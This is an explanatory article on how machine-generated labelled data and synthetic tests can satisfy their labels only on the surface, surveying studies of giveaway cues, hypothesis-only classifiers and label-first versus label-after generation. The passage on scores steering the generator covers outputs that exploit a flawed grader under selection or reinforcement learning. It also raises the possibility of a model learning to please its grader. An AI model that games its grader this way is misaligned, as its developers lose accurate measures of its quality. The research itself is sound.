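# Gaming of AI-generated labels and synthetic data

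## How models produce labelled data, and how a label can be met only on the surface

Labelled data are examples paired with the answers a machine-learning model should learn to give, such as an email marked "spam", a film review marked "positive", or a photograph with a box round each car. People used to supply both the examples and the labels, but developers now give much of that work to language and image models. They prompt a model to write a thousand spam emails, or to label a thousand existing emails, and then train another model on the output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, lists instructions, dialogues, reasoning traces and entire training corpora among the things that models now write to train other models.

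Data that a model generates to fit a label can lack the property the label describes. A message written under the label "deceptive" may contain no deception, or its deception may be so stereotyped that a model trained on it learns little beyond the stereotype. "Gaming" a label means satisfying it only in name or on the surface, as in these examples. The term also covers outputs that score highly with an automatic grader but lack the quality the grader is meant to measure.

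### Generator, labeller and student

The generator is the model that writes or draws the data. A labeller, which may be a model or a person, assigns a label or a score to finished data. The student is the model that trains on the resulting data or scores. *Making Large Language Models Better Data Creators* (Lee, Pujara and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes labellers from generators by direction. A labeller predicts a label y from an item x, while a generator produces x given y. One model can fill several of these roles, which causes problems of its own.

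Lee and colleagues give three reasons to train a student instead of having a large model do the task directly: cost, response times already promised to customers, and worries about sending private data to someone else's model. A small custom model avoids these problems, but it needs a lot of labelled data, and human labels are slow and expensive. Early work therefore used language models in place of human annotators. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) describes a later shift towards models that write the dataset themselves, and attributes this to a growing scarcity of high-quality natural text.

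Medical researchers have further reasons to use synthetic data. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, survey the use of invented patient messages, ambulance reports and nurses' handovers. An invented message describes no real patient, so researchers can share it without the consent and anonymisation that a real one requires. The scenario given to the generator also supplies a provisional label, which saves experts time, and developers can generate more examples of rare emergencies when they need them.

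A labeller needs raw items that resemble those the student model will be given, and a random sample may contain very few rare cases. A generator needs a label that is meaningful on its own. It can write a "positive" film review, but the label "yes" doesn't specify what to write unless the prompt includes the question it answers.

### Two orders of work

In label-first generation, the developer chooses a label and the generator writes an item to fit it. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) generate film reviews this way in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*. They first prompt the model to imagine that it reviews films on IMDB, then use a second prompt to set the style, word limit and sentiment, positive or negative. The requested sentiment becomes the review's label, and the method does not require anyone to read the review to check that it fits.

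Label-after generation turns this round. The generator writes an item without a requested label, and a labeller then reads it and assigns one. He, Nassar and colleagues (2021), in *Generate, Annotate, and Learn*, write both orders as ways of splitting the same joint probability of items and labels:

P(x, y) = P(y) P(x|y) = P(x) P(y|x)

The left-hand product describes label-first generation, which draws a label and then an item given that label. The right-hand product describes label-after generation, which draws an item and then a label given that item. The two products are equal for the true probabilities, so the order would make no difference if a developer could sample from those. A developer only has models that approximate them, so the order affects where errors enter the data.

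Label-first work gives a developer exact control over P(y), since they can ask for 500 items of each kind. But whether the items fit their labels then depends on how well the generator approximates P(x|y). If it writes a lukewarm review under "positive", the review enters the dataset with that label. In label-after work, the fit depends on the labeller instead. *Understanding Trade-offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (Trabucco, Wani and colleagues, 2025) describes the same choice for images, as "image-first" and "labels-first". With images first, the student in effect learns the labeller's skills, so the labeller's performance limits what the student can learn from the data. Starting from the labels could remove that limit, but it requires an image model that can place objects exactly where the label puts them. For text, He and colleagues prefer labelling afterwards and give a formal argument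 for it.

Some pipelines mix the two orders. *Two Directions for Clinical Data Generation with Large Language Models* (2024), which concerns signs of Alzheimer's disease in medical notes, calls them "data-to-label" and "label-to-data". In its data-to-label half, a language model labels sentences from real hospital records. In its label-to-data half, GPT-4 receives guidelines that define nine categories of sign and symptom, writes a note, and then picks out sentences from that note and assigns them categories. GPT-4 assigns these labels after writing the text, but it has the definitions before it starts, and the text it labels is its own.

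### Wrong labels and giveaway cues

The requested label is the one the generator had to satisfy, and it stays with the item unless someone changes it. The label is wrong if a careful reader of the item would reject it. For example, if a prompt asks for a deceptive message and the model writes a truthful note about a delivery, the note has the wrong label, "deceptive".

Even when every label is correct, generated data can have another kind of fault, called a giveaway cue. This is a surface feature, such as a word, that predicts the label in the generated data but does not reliably predict it in the world. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for finding these cues. The method looks for surface patterns that recur across examples but are not logically necessary for the task, and writes each one as a rule that a computer can mark true or false for any text. Human writers also leave cues. *Mitigating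 Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) examines a collection of sentence pairs in which the words "nobody is" occur only in pairs labelled as contradictions.

An invented example shows how much damage a cue can do. Suppose a developer wants to train a student model to detect deception and prompts a generator for 500 deceptive and 500 honest messages. All 1,000 labels are correct, but 90% of the deceptive messages contain the phrase "trust me", and none of the honest ones do. A rule that labels a message deceptive if and only if it contains the phrase would be 95% accurate on this data. If only 5% of real deceptive messages contain the phrase, and honest ones still never do, the rule would be 52.5% accurate on 500 real messages of each kind, little better than chance.

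| Invented figures | Generated messages | Real messages |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, with "trust me" | 450 | 25 |
| Deceptive, without it | 50 | 475 |
| Honest, with "trust me" | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, without it | 500 | 500 |
| Rule is right on | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 525 of 1,000 (52.5%) |

The 52.5% accuracy overstates how well the rule detects deception. The rule labels nearly every message honest, so it gets all 500 honest messages right but catches only 25 of the 500 deceptive ones. If honest people also wrote "trust me" in 5% of their messages, its accuracy would fall to 50%.

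A student could score 100% on the generated messages by learning to recognise deception properly, but the phrase is much easier to learn. Once the student relies on it, only the 50 deceptive messages without the phrase still produce errors that training could correct. The usual check, testing the student on generated messages set aside from training, would not reveal the problem either, because those messages contain the phrase about as often as the rest and the rule again scores about 95%.

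Relabelling does not fix this fault. A careful reader who checks all 1,000 messages will confirm every label, but the phrase will still appear in 450 of the deceptive messages and the rule will still score 95%. To repair the set, someone has to change the messages, for instance until the phrase appears equally often in both classes. Relabelling would work if the set had no such phrase and the generator had instead written 50 harmless messages under "deceptive", because the same reader would move those 50 to "honest" and so remove the error.

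The two faults can also reinforce each other. If a labeller has learned from one dataset to treat "trust me" as a sign of deception, then when it labels the next one, it will mark honest messages containing the phrase as deceptive.

### Keeping the request out of sight

A labeller who knows that a message was requested as "deceptive" may read deception into it. Independent labelling removes this source of bias by giving the labeller, whether a model or a person, only the finished item and not the requested label. Developers can combine this with label-first generation. In several of the pipelines that Apartsin and Aperstein present, the prompt fixes the label, and an independent model then audits each record before it enters the dataset. A labeller that doesn't know the requested label can still share the generator's blind spots, and Apartsin and Aperstein warn that such a critic may certify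 the generator's errors.

With a separated description, a model or person first states what the item contains, again without seeing the label or the request, and a labeller then assigns the label or score from that statement. For one of the invented messages, the description might read: "The sender claims to have posted the parcel on Monday; on Tuesday the same sender told a colleague that it was still on the desk." A labeller can infer deception from this without seeing the phrase "trust me". If a label looks odd, a reader can check whether the description misreports the message or the labeller drew the wrong conclusion. However, the labeller cannot use anything the description omits.

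Both measures act on labels. If the student afterwards trains on the original messages, it trains on "trust me" as before.

### Scores that steer the generator

A labeller can mark finished data, but its verdicts can also change the model that produces the data. The most thorough way to do this is reinforcement learning. A model produces an output, the output receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it that fix its behaviour) to make high-scoring outputs more likely. No simple program can score a quality such as helpfulness, so developers often train a reward model to do it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard method. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model gives each answer a number, r. If r_c is the number for the answer they chose and r_r the number for the one they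 rejected, the reward model's probability for that choice is 1/(1 + e^−(r_c − r_r)). Equal numbers give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the gap between the two numbers, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. Lambert calls the signal at best a proxy for the real objective.

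A language model can replace the annotators in these comparisons. Developers can also skip the reward model and prompt a language model, called a judge, to grade the outputs directly, often against a written list of criteria. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has the reverse. Bias is the greater worry for gaming because scattered mistakes partly cancel out over many examples, while a mistake that recurs every time pushes training in a consistent direction.

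How much a labeller's mistakes can shape the data depends on how much the developer uses its score. When the developer uses it least, the generator only follows a prompt. It receives no score, and nothing searches for outputs that the labeller would misjudge. If "trust me" appears too often, the generator probably learned to associate the phrase with liars from its training text.

Selecting among drafts has a stronger effect. The generator writes several drafts, and only the one the labeller scores highest enters the dataset. Suppose, to continue the invented example, that one draft in twenty contains "trust me" and that the labeller always scores such drafts above the others. The phrase appears in 5% of the dataset with one draft per message, but in 56% with the best of 16, which is the chance that at least one of the 16 contains it (1 − 0.95^16). The generator's weights have not changed,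 and it might have written every message in the dataset anyway. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites an upper bound on how far choosing the best of n drafts can shift the distribution of outputs from the generator's own. The shift, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions), is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 drafts.

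Training the generator's weights on the score is the strongest of the three methods. What the generator learns from one prompt carries over to the next. If "trust me" keeps earning top marks, the generator writes it more often, so later rounds contain more of it and further training starts from that higher rate. Wahi notes that changing the weights can also make the generator produce outputs that were previously so unlikely that a feasible number of drafts might never have included them. He also describes another method, in which a person or program repeatedly revises a prompt to improve a score. This goes beyond following a prompt because instructions are kept or dropped according to the score.

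Optimising harder against a labeller does not always do more harm, because the harm also depends on where the labeller's errors lie. As Wahi points out, a labeller that overrates every item by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selecting the items it scores highest does no damage. Even a mild method can do considerable damage when the labeller wrongly gives a high score to something the generator already writes often.

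None of these arrangements needs a player who knows the rules and means to get round them, although the word "gaming" suggests one. A generator that only follows a prompt has no score to maximise. Under selection, a sorting step chooses which outputs to keep and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. Under training, an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely, and Wahi stresses that it need not contain any representation of the scorer's defect. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier research on proxies that the gap between measured and true quality widens under pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, adds that qualities a measure leaves out can stay neglected without any malicious agent. A trained model might, in principle, also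 represent its grader and aim to please it, but a dataset full of "trust me" would not be evidence of that.

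## Sentence pairs written to a requested label

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For some of the best-known data for this task, people were given a label first and then wrote a sentence to fit it.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues released the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) in 2015. They showed crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one definitely false. The original caption became the premise, and each new caption became a hypothesis labeled according to what the worker had been asked to write. For the caption "Two women are hiking in the wilderness",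 SNLI has "There are two women outdoors" as an entailment and "There are two women in the living room" as a contradiction. The living-room sentence counts as a contradiction only because both captions describe the same photograph.

A worker who needs a false caption quickly can negate the one on the screen. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* attributes SNLI's "nobody is" contradictions to this shortcut. It finds a similar shortcut in the entailments, which workers often wrote by replacing a detail with something more general. Researchers in this field call the resulting cues that give away the label "annotation artifacts".

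### A classifier that never sees the caption

The hypothesis-only test measures how much these habits reveal about the labels. Researchers train a classifier on the hypotheses and their labels, without the premises. "There are two women in the living room" contradicts nothing without its premise, so the classifier would be right about a third of the time if the wording held no clues to the label. According to *Judging by the Cover* (2026), hypothesis-only models reached about 67% on SNLI in 2018.

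Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, asked whether language models would leave fewer cues than crowd workers did. They gave the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, changed slightly so that a program could read the answers, to GPT-4, Llama 2 (the 70-billion-parameter chat version), Mistral 7B and Google's PaLM 2. Each model wrote three captions for every premise in a third of SNLI's training set, which gave 133,629 pairs, and another 6,525 pairs for evaluation. On average, the models' captions shared only about a fifth to a quarter of their words with the human captions for the same premise and label, so the models weren't simply reciting SNLI.

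Proebsting and Poliak then checked 300 pairs from each source by hand. They agreed with less than 80% of PaLM 2's labels and dropped its data from the rest of the study. They trained two hypothesis-only classifiers on the remaining sets. One was Naive Bayes, which here classifies text based only on which words occur, regardless of order. The other was BERT, a small language model that researchers often fine-tune to classify text.

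| Who wrote the hypotheses | Hand check agrees with label | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Naive Bayes, hypothesis only | BERT, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 92.7% | 87% | 95% | 96% | 64% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 84% | 99% | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Llama 2 | 89.7% | 73% | 98% | 98% | 85% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7% | 70% | 91% | 90% | 80% | 86% |
| PaLM 2 | 77.0% | 62% | 90% | 79% | not tested | not tested |

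GPT-4's labels were about as accurate as the crowd's. The gap between 94.3% and 92.7% is five pairs out of 300, too few to call GPT-4 better. But GPT-4's hypotheses contained far stronger cues to the label. Without the premise, BERT mislabeled 28% of the SNLI hypotheses and only 4% of GPT-4's. A developer who relied on the hand check alone would have chosen GPT-4's data, which a student model could most easily learn to label without the premise.

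Among the three models that stayed in the study, the one with the most accurate labels also left the strongest cues. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. A generator that uses a formula for false captions will seldom write a true one by mistake, and the formula is itself a cue. Wrong labels, by contrast, limit the score that any classifier can reach, including one that relies on cues.

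### Words that give the label away

To find the cues, Proebsting and Poliak computed, for each word w and label l, the share of the word's occurrences that fall under that label:

p(l|w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

They kept words for which this share was at least 0.8 and sorted them by frequency, because even a perfect cue barely helps a classifier if it occurs only ten times. The table lists some of these words.

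| Writer | Word | Label it gives away | p(l\|w) | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | sleeping | contradiction | 0.84 | 1,747 |
| Crowd workers | Nobody | contradiction | 0.93 | 592 |
| GPT-4 | swimming | contradiction | 0.92 | 16,281 |
| GPT-4 | outdoors | entailment | 0.97 | 8,182 |
| GPT-4 | friends | neutral | 0.94 | 3,439 |
| Llama 2 | Someone | neutral | 1.00 | 4,092 |
| Llama 2 | celebrity | contradiction | 0.92 | 2,359 |
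| Mistral 7B | There | entailment | 0.99 | 16,707 |
| Mistral 7B | bench | contradiction | 0.87 | 8,545 |

The crowd workers' give-away words are nearly as reliable as the models', but much rarer. "Sleeping" appears in roughly 3% of the human contradictions, while "swimming" appears in about a third of GPT-4's. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set GPT-4 generated, and "sitting on a bench" occurs thousands of times in Mistral's.

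GPT-4's answer for the two hikers was "Two women are swimming in a pool". It is a good answer because nobody can hike and swim at once, but it would also work for most photographs of people doing something on dry land. It becomes a problem when it is repeated thousands of times. SNLI's crowd workers were advised not to reuse the same sentence, and they could remember what they had written for the last caption. The models received each caption in a separate prompt, so they had no record of their earlier answers and could not avoid repeating them.

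The prompt supplied other cues. Its example of a true caption was "There are animals outdoors", and its false one had pets "sitting on a couch". An earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), traces many of the words that give away the label to these examples. "There" marks entailments for GPT-4, and "sitting" and "couch" mark contradictions for Mistral. Language models tend to copy features of the examples they are given, so a single example per label, repeated in every prompt, can influence the whole dataset.

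A classifier needs very few words to exploit all this. When Proebsting and Poliak gave Naive Bayes only the ten most informative words from each training set, it still scored above 60% accuracy on every model-written set. On SNLI, it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

Both the human and the model-written captions also reflect gender stereotypes. Women tend to appear with clothes and leisure activities, and men with physical activity and work. Some contradictions swap one gender for the other. When the premise mentions women, GPT-4's false captions contain "men", "suits" and "business" more often than chance would predict.

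### Cues that carry over from one writer to another

Proebsting and Poliak also tested each hypothesis-only classifier on the other writers' data. These are the results for BERT, with the training set on the left:

| Trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral 7B | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
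| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

Every figure is well above a third, so all four writers share some habits. They generalise to make a caption true, add a motive or a relationship to make it uncertain, and choose an incompatible activity to make it false. Data from a second model would therefore not be a safe check on the first. A student model that had learned GPT-4's cues would still do fairly well on Llama 2's hypotheses without understanding either set.

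Oddly, a classifier that learned its cues from human captions scored higher on GPT-4's captions (88%) than on other human ones, which suggests that GPT-4 followed the crowd's habits more consistently than the crowd did. It may have learned them from SNLI, if the corpus was in its training text. The low word overlap rules out wholesale copying, but GPT-4 could still have learned the style. Proebsting and Poliak had hoped to test for such contamination by including models whose training data is public, but those models failed to write accurate entailments in early trials.

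### Newer generators

The experiment used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, along with Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which were also released in 2023. Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment with models from 2025 or 2026.

The nearest thing is a small set of pairs that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) built for a different purpose in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*. They took premises from Wikipedia text that appeared after 1 September 2026 and had GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick write one hypothesis per label. One prompt used the annotation instructions and training examples from MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with text from many genres. The other included an instruction to avoid the best-known cues to the label, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the requested label, and the researchers kept only pairs for which every volunteer's label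 matched the requested one. This left 168 pairs from the first prompt and 148 from the second.

A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI scored 65.5% on the pairs in MultiNLI's style, against 54.3% on MultiNLI's own human-written pairs. Newer models given human instructions and human examples therefore still seem to produce the human cues more strongly than people do, as GPT-4 did. The same classifier scored 41.9% on the pairs from the cue-avoiding prompt, so asking for a label does not make the cues unavoidable. But this classifier can detect only the cues that MultiNLI's writers left. If GPT-5.5 overuses a different phrase, comparable to "swimming in a pool", the test would miss it, and a few hundred pairs would be too few to show it clearly.

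### Whether the cues harm a student

A cue in the data matters only if the student depends on it. Proebsting and Poliak leave open whether students do. They cite earlier work which found that inference models still use the premise, even though they could score well without it.

*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) tests the question directly, with a different cue. In MultiNLI, a hypothesis that uses only words from its premise is usually entailed by it. HANS, a test set that Tom McCoy and colleagues published in 2019, includes pairs for which this rule fails. In an invented example, "The lawyer who thanked the judge left early" does not entail "The judge left early". A hypothesis-only classifier could not use this cue, because the cue is the overlap between the two sentences.

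The student and the generator were both versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Zhang and Pavlick prepared six students, which had trained on anywhere from none to all 391,722 of the available MultiNLI pairs. They trained the generator on MultiNLI as well and had it write 1.8 million pairs to requested labels, with no filter for quality. Each student then trained on a further 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 pairs of one of three types:

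- human-written pairs from MultiNLI
- a random sample of the synthetic pairs
- synthetic pairs that Zhang and Pavlick chose so that every entailment, and no other pair, had complete word overlap

Zhang and Pavlick expected the random synthetic sample to raise scores on MultiNLI and lower them on HANS. This happened only for the student that started with 20,000 pairs. The student that started with the full set also lost a fair amount on HANS, but the loss did not grow steadily with the amount of synthetic data, and they call it inconclusive. In most settings, human-written data helped more on HANS, or hurt less, than synthetic data did. The synthetic pairs thus lowered HANS scores less, and less consistently, than the hypothesis predicted.

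The accuracy of students trained on the deliberately biased sample fell towards zero on the HANS pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong label, so the experiment could have detected a large effect.

Zhang and Pavlick's counts help explain the largely null result. Complete overlap was more than twice as common in the generated entailments as in the human ones (3.9% against 1.6%), but it was also more common in the generated pairs with the other two labels. About 92% of all pairs with complete overlap were entailments in the synthetic data, compared with 90% in the human data. The generator made the cue more frequent but hardly more reliable, and only about 1.5% of the synthetic pairs had it.

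The word "swimming" appears in about 12% of all the pairs GPT-4 wrote for Proebsting and Poliak, eight times that share. Zhang and Pavlick's generator had trained on hundreds of thousands of human pairs and largely reproduced their proportions, while GPT-4 worked from a prompt with one example per label. Zhang and Pavlick's null result is therefore good evidence about a generator that imitates a large human dataset, but weak evidence about one that writes from instructions.

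Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, studied a more obvious cue, the name of the label itself. They had six open models write technical text for 64 categories of assistive technology, such as cochlear implants. The generated texts named their category in 79–91% of cases, against 50% for real patents. When they masked the names, the student kept at least 86% of its improvement, which suggests it had learned more than to spot them. With only 165 real patents to learn from, the student scored 0.120 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false categories. Adding synthetic text raised this to 0.702, but repeating the real patents until the dataset was the same size raised it to 0.678, so most of the improvement did not depend on synthetic text.

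*When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) also reports a null result. It studies multiple-choice questions for reinforcement learning in which a human wrote the right answer and a model wrote the wrong ones. Surface statistics separated the two only slightly better than chance. A student model trained on these questions relied on these surface cues no more than one trained on a version with every option paraphrased. But training lasted only 60 steps, and the first student got 28% of the original questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. It had barely learned the task, so the result is weak evidence about which shortcuts it would come to rely on.

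Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight existing language models on their new pairs, without training any of them on the pairs. They deleted all the nouns, which removes much of what a reader needs but leaves cues such as "not", and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept. Every model kept more on the pairs in MultiNLI's style (50–75%) than on the pairs from the cue-avoiding prompt (37–57%). When the researchers instead kept only nouns and verbs, which deletes the cue words, all seven models tested this way kept more on the cue-avoiding pairs. The models can evidently use the cues but don't need them, since they scored between 93% and 98% on the intact cue-avoiding pairs.

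### Tests that a model writes

A cue in a test set does harm even without any training, because a model that uses the cue scores as well as one that draws the inference. A test can also fail because it is too easy, even if every answer in it is right. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) compared two human-written reading tests with versions written by GPT-4-Turbo. The tests were CondaQA, which asks about the implications of a negated statement in a passage, and DROP, which asks questions that require counting, arithmetic or comparison.

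Prompting the model with the original crowd workers' instructions gave poor results, so Gill and colleagues wrote new prompts that led it through the task in steps. The model wrote eight questions for each passage, and further model calls were used to select the first one that met a list of requirements. One member of the team judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions in the final samples valid. Sixteen researchers and doctoral students in language processing then compared human and generated items on how well they met the written specification, without being told which was which. They preferred the generated items more often than the human ones in five of six categories, though sometimes by very little.

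Gill and colleagues next tested five models on both versions, using only generated items that had passed the validity check. CondaQA has an especially demanding score, which requires a model to answer the same question correctly for a passage and three edited versions of it. The edits change the wording, the scope or the presence of the negation.

| Model | CondaQA accuracy: human / generated | CondaQA, all four versions right: human / generated | DROP score: human / generated |
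|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 / 79.7 | 39.5 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 / 84.1 | 37.2 / 47.7 | 61.7 / 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 / 83.1 | 41.9 / 52.3 | 74.3 / 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 / 81.4 | 51.2 / 36.4 | 50.5 / 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 / 76.3 | 39.5 / 38.6 | 57.9 / 75.8 |

The generated questions were easier for every model on the two basic scores, by at least 16 points on DROP. The main exception was Llama 3.3, which did much worse on the generated sets of four. GPT-4o moved from last of the five models on the human CondaQA questions to first on the generated ones, so a developer could not use the generated version even to rank models. The samples were small, and gaps of a few points between neighbouring models may be noise, but a move from last to first is less likely to be.

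GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote the questions, gained less on CondaQA than any model except Llama 3.3, so familiarity with its own style does not explain the pattern. Gill and colleagues suggest that the generated items may follow systematic patterns or lack the variety of human-written ones, and also note that human CondaQA questions tend to be much longer. They did not run the equivalent of a hypothesis-only test, which could have shown how much of the ease came from cues and how much from simpler questions. Their method may also have contributed, since prompts that break a task into steps and filters that enforce a specification could both favour simple items. The generated questions met the specification for validity well enough to satisfy expert readers, but those readers were not asked to judge difficulty.

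## Generating text first and labelling it afterwards

A generator that never receives a label cannot tailor its text to one. Xuanli He and colleagues built a method on this idea in 2021. It suits a developer who has some labelled examples of a task but no more text of the same kind. Unlabelled text is plentiful, but text that fits a particular task can be hard to find, especially when each item must be a pair of sentences related in a certain way.

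### The procedure

1. The developer takes the labelled examples and removes the labels.
2. A generator trains on the remaining texts until it can write similar ones. He and colleagues used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.
3. The generator writes up to 40 times as many new texts as there were originals. It gets no instruction, only a marker that opens a text, and the variety comes from random sampling. He and colleagues dropped duplicates and any sample with the wrong number of sentences, but did not filter for quality.
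4. The best available classifier, trained on the original labelled examples, labels the new texts. It gives each one a soft label, which is a probability for every class (say, 80% positive and 20% negative) instead of a single choice.
5. The student trains on the real and synthetic examples together.

If the classifier in step 4 is larger than the student, the method is a form of knowledge distillation. He et al. used RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer successor to BERT, to label generated texts for a six-layer student. The student's average score on GLUE, a standard collection of English language tasks, rose from 81.2 with the real examples alone to 84.3 with the generated texts added. When the student learned from the large model's soft labels on only the original texts, it scored 81.5, so most of the improvement depended on the new texts.

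In self-training, the classifier and the student are the same size, and each trained student can label the texts again for the next round. This raised the average score of RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of RoBERTa-large, from 86.2 to 87.4 in two rounds, with no further gain from a third.

### Where each kind of data pulls the student

He and colleagues also give a mathematical argument against label-first data. Suppose a developer draws a label y with probability P(y), and the generator then writes a text x with probability g(x|y). The student f gives that label a probability f(y|x) and pays a penalty of −log f(y|x), which is small when the probability is high. This is the usual cross-entropy loss. With an unlimited supply of such data, the average penalty is

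R(f) = Σ_y P(y) Σ_x g(x|y) [−log f(y|x)]

The next step is to collect all the terms that concern one text. The generator writes x with total probability m(x) = Σ_y′ g(x|y′)P(y′), where the sum runs over all labels. Among those occurrences, the share that the developer requested under label y is

q(y|x) = g(x|y)P(y) / m(x)

The average penalty then becomes

R(f) = Σ_x m(x) Σ_y q(y|x) [−log f(y|x)]

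For each text, the inner sum equals the entropy of q, which the student cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and f. That divergence is zero when f equals q and positive otherwise, so the best possible student is q. Applying Bayes' rule to the generator gives q, so a student that trains on enough label-first data becomes the classifier implied by the generator.

Suppose a generator writes "Trust me, the parcel is on its way" in nine of every million messages requested as deceptive and one of every million requested as honest. If the developer requests both kinds equally often, the ideal student will assign a 90% probability to this message being deceptive. That figure depends on how often the generator writes the message for each kind of request, not on how often real senders of it are lying.

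The same algebra applies to label-after data. If the generator writes x without a label and a labeller h then assigns it the probabilities h(y|x), the penalty is lowest when the student f equals h. Label-first data therefore pulls the student towards the classifier q, while label-after data pulls it towards h, so the better order is the one that uses the better classifier. He et al. assume that classifiers made from generators are less accurate than those trained directly to classify, and conclude that the labeller is the better choice.

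Their own argument has an awkward consequence for self-training, which they point out. There, the labeller is the student's previous version. The penalty on the synthetic texts is lowest if the new student copies that version exactly, so self-labelled data alone gives it no reason to improve. He and colleagues therefore keep the real labels in the training objective as an anchor:

λ × (average penalty on real examples) + (1 − λ) × (average penalty on synthetic examples)

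They set λ to 0.5 for self-training and 0.2 for distillation. Copying the previous version would still minimise the whole sum if that version already had the lowest possible penalty on the real examples. But developers rarely train a classifier to that point, because they stop when its accuracy on held-out examples is best. This leaves the next version room to fit the real labels more closely, while the synthetic texts keep it near a classifier that works. This explains how self-training could help, but it doesn't prove that it will. Distillation needs this explanation less, because copying a larger and more accurate model is already an improvement.

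### Requested labels against a classifier's labels

He and colleagues compared labelling before and after generation on four GLUE tasks. They trained another GPT-2 to write text for a requested label. They then trained a RoBERTa-base student on the real examples and the generated texts, once keeping the requested labels for those texts and once using a classifier's labels instead.

| Synthetic texts | Source of labels | Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | Entailment (RTE) | Paraphrase (MRPC) | Grammar (CoLA) |
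|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.8 | 78.8 | 90.1 | 63.6 |
| Written to a label | Request | 92.9 | 74.4 | 86.0 | 58.4 |
| Written to a label | Classifier | 95.4 | 81.0 | 91.4 | 65.2 |
| Written without a label | Classifier | 95.3 | 81.4 | 91.7 | 65.1 |

Adding the synthetic texts with their requested labels lowered the student's score by 1.9 to 5.2 points compared with using no synthetic data. The labels caused the drop, since the same texts with the classifier's labels improved the score on every task, by about as much as texts written without a label.

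The classifier's labels had one advantage unrelated to their accuracy, because they were soft, whereas a requested label is a single choice. Another experiment suggests the size of this advantage. When He and colleagues reduced the classifier's labels to single choices, on texts written without a label, scores fell by 0.3 to 0.9 points on three tasks and by 2.1 on CoLA. Scores were 2.5 to 6.8 points lower with requested labels than with the classifier's labels on the same texts, so softness explains only part of the gap.

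To see how often the requested labels were wrong, He and colleagues had one person label 100 texts that had been generated to match requested labels for RTE, where the only task is to decide whether one passage entails another. The table compares that person's labels with three other sets of labels.

| Label | Agrees with the human label | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Requested label | 72% | 71.4 |
| GPT-2 trained as a classifier | 86% | 87.0 |
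| RoBERTa classifier | 90% | 91.4 |

More than a quarter of the requested labels were wrong, on a task where guessing would get about half right. A sample of 100 is large enough to distinguish 72% from 90%, but not 86% from 90%. The sample covers only one task, and the labels were checked against a single annotator's opinion.

All ten of RoBERTa's errors were in the same direction, while the requested labels erred in both. It is unclear which direction, because the published precision and recall cannot both be right. They imply that the annotator marked 55, 63 or 45 texts as positive, depending on the row, although there was only one set of human labels. Swapping the two columns gives 53 in every row, and RoBERTa would then have found all 53 and wrongly marked ten more as positive. This small sample fits the pattern Lambert describes for preference data, in which a model makes fewer mistakes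 than other labellers, but more consistent ones.

### Whether direct classifiers are still better

The mathematical argument holds only if q, the classifier made from the generator, is worse than a direct classifier. He and colleagues did not measure this, but cite a 2019 study of image generators by Suman Ravuri and Oriol Vinyals. The 100-text check offers some indirect support, since GPT-2 labelled texts correctly more often than it wrote texts that fitted a requested label.

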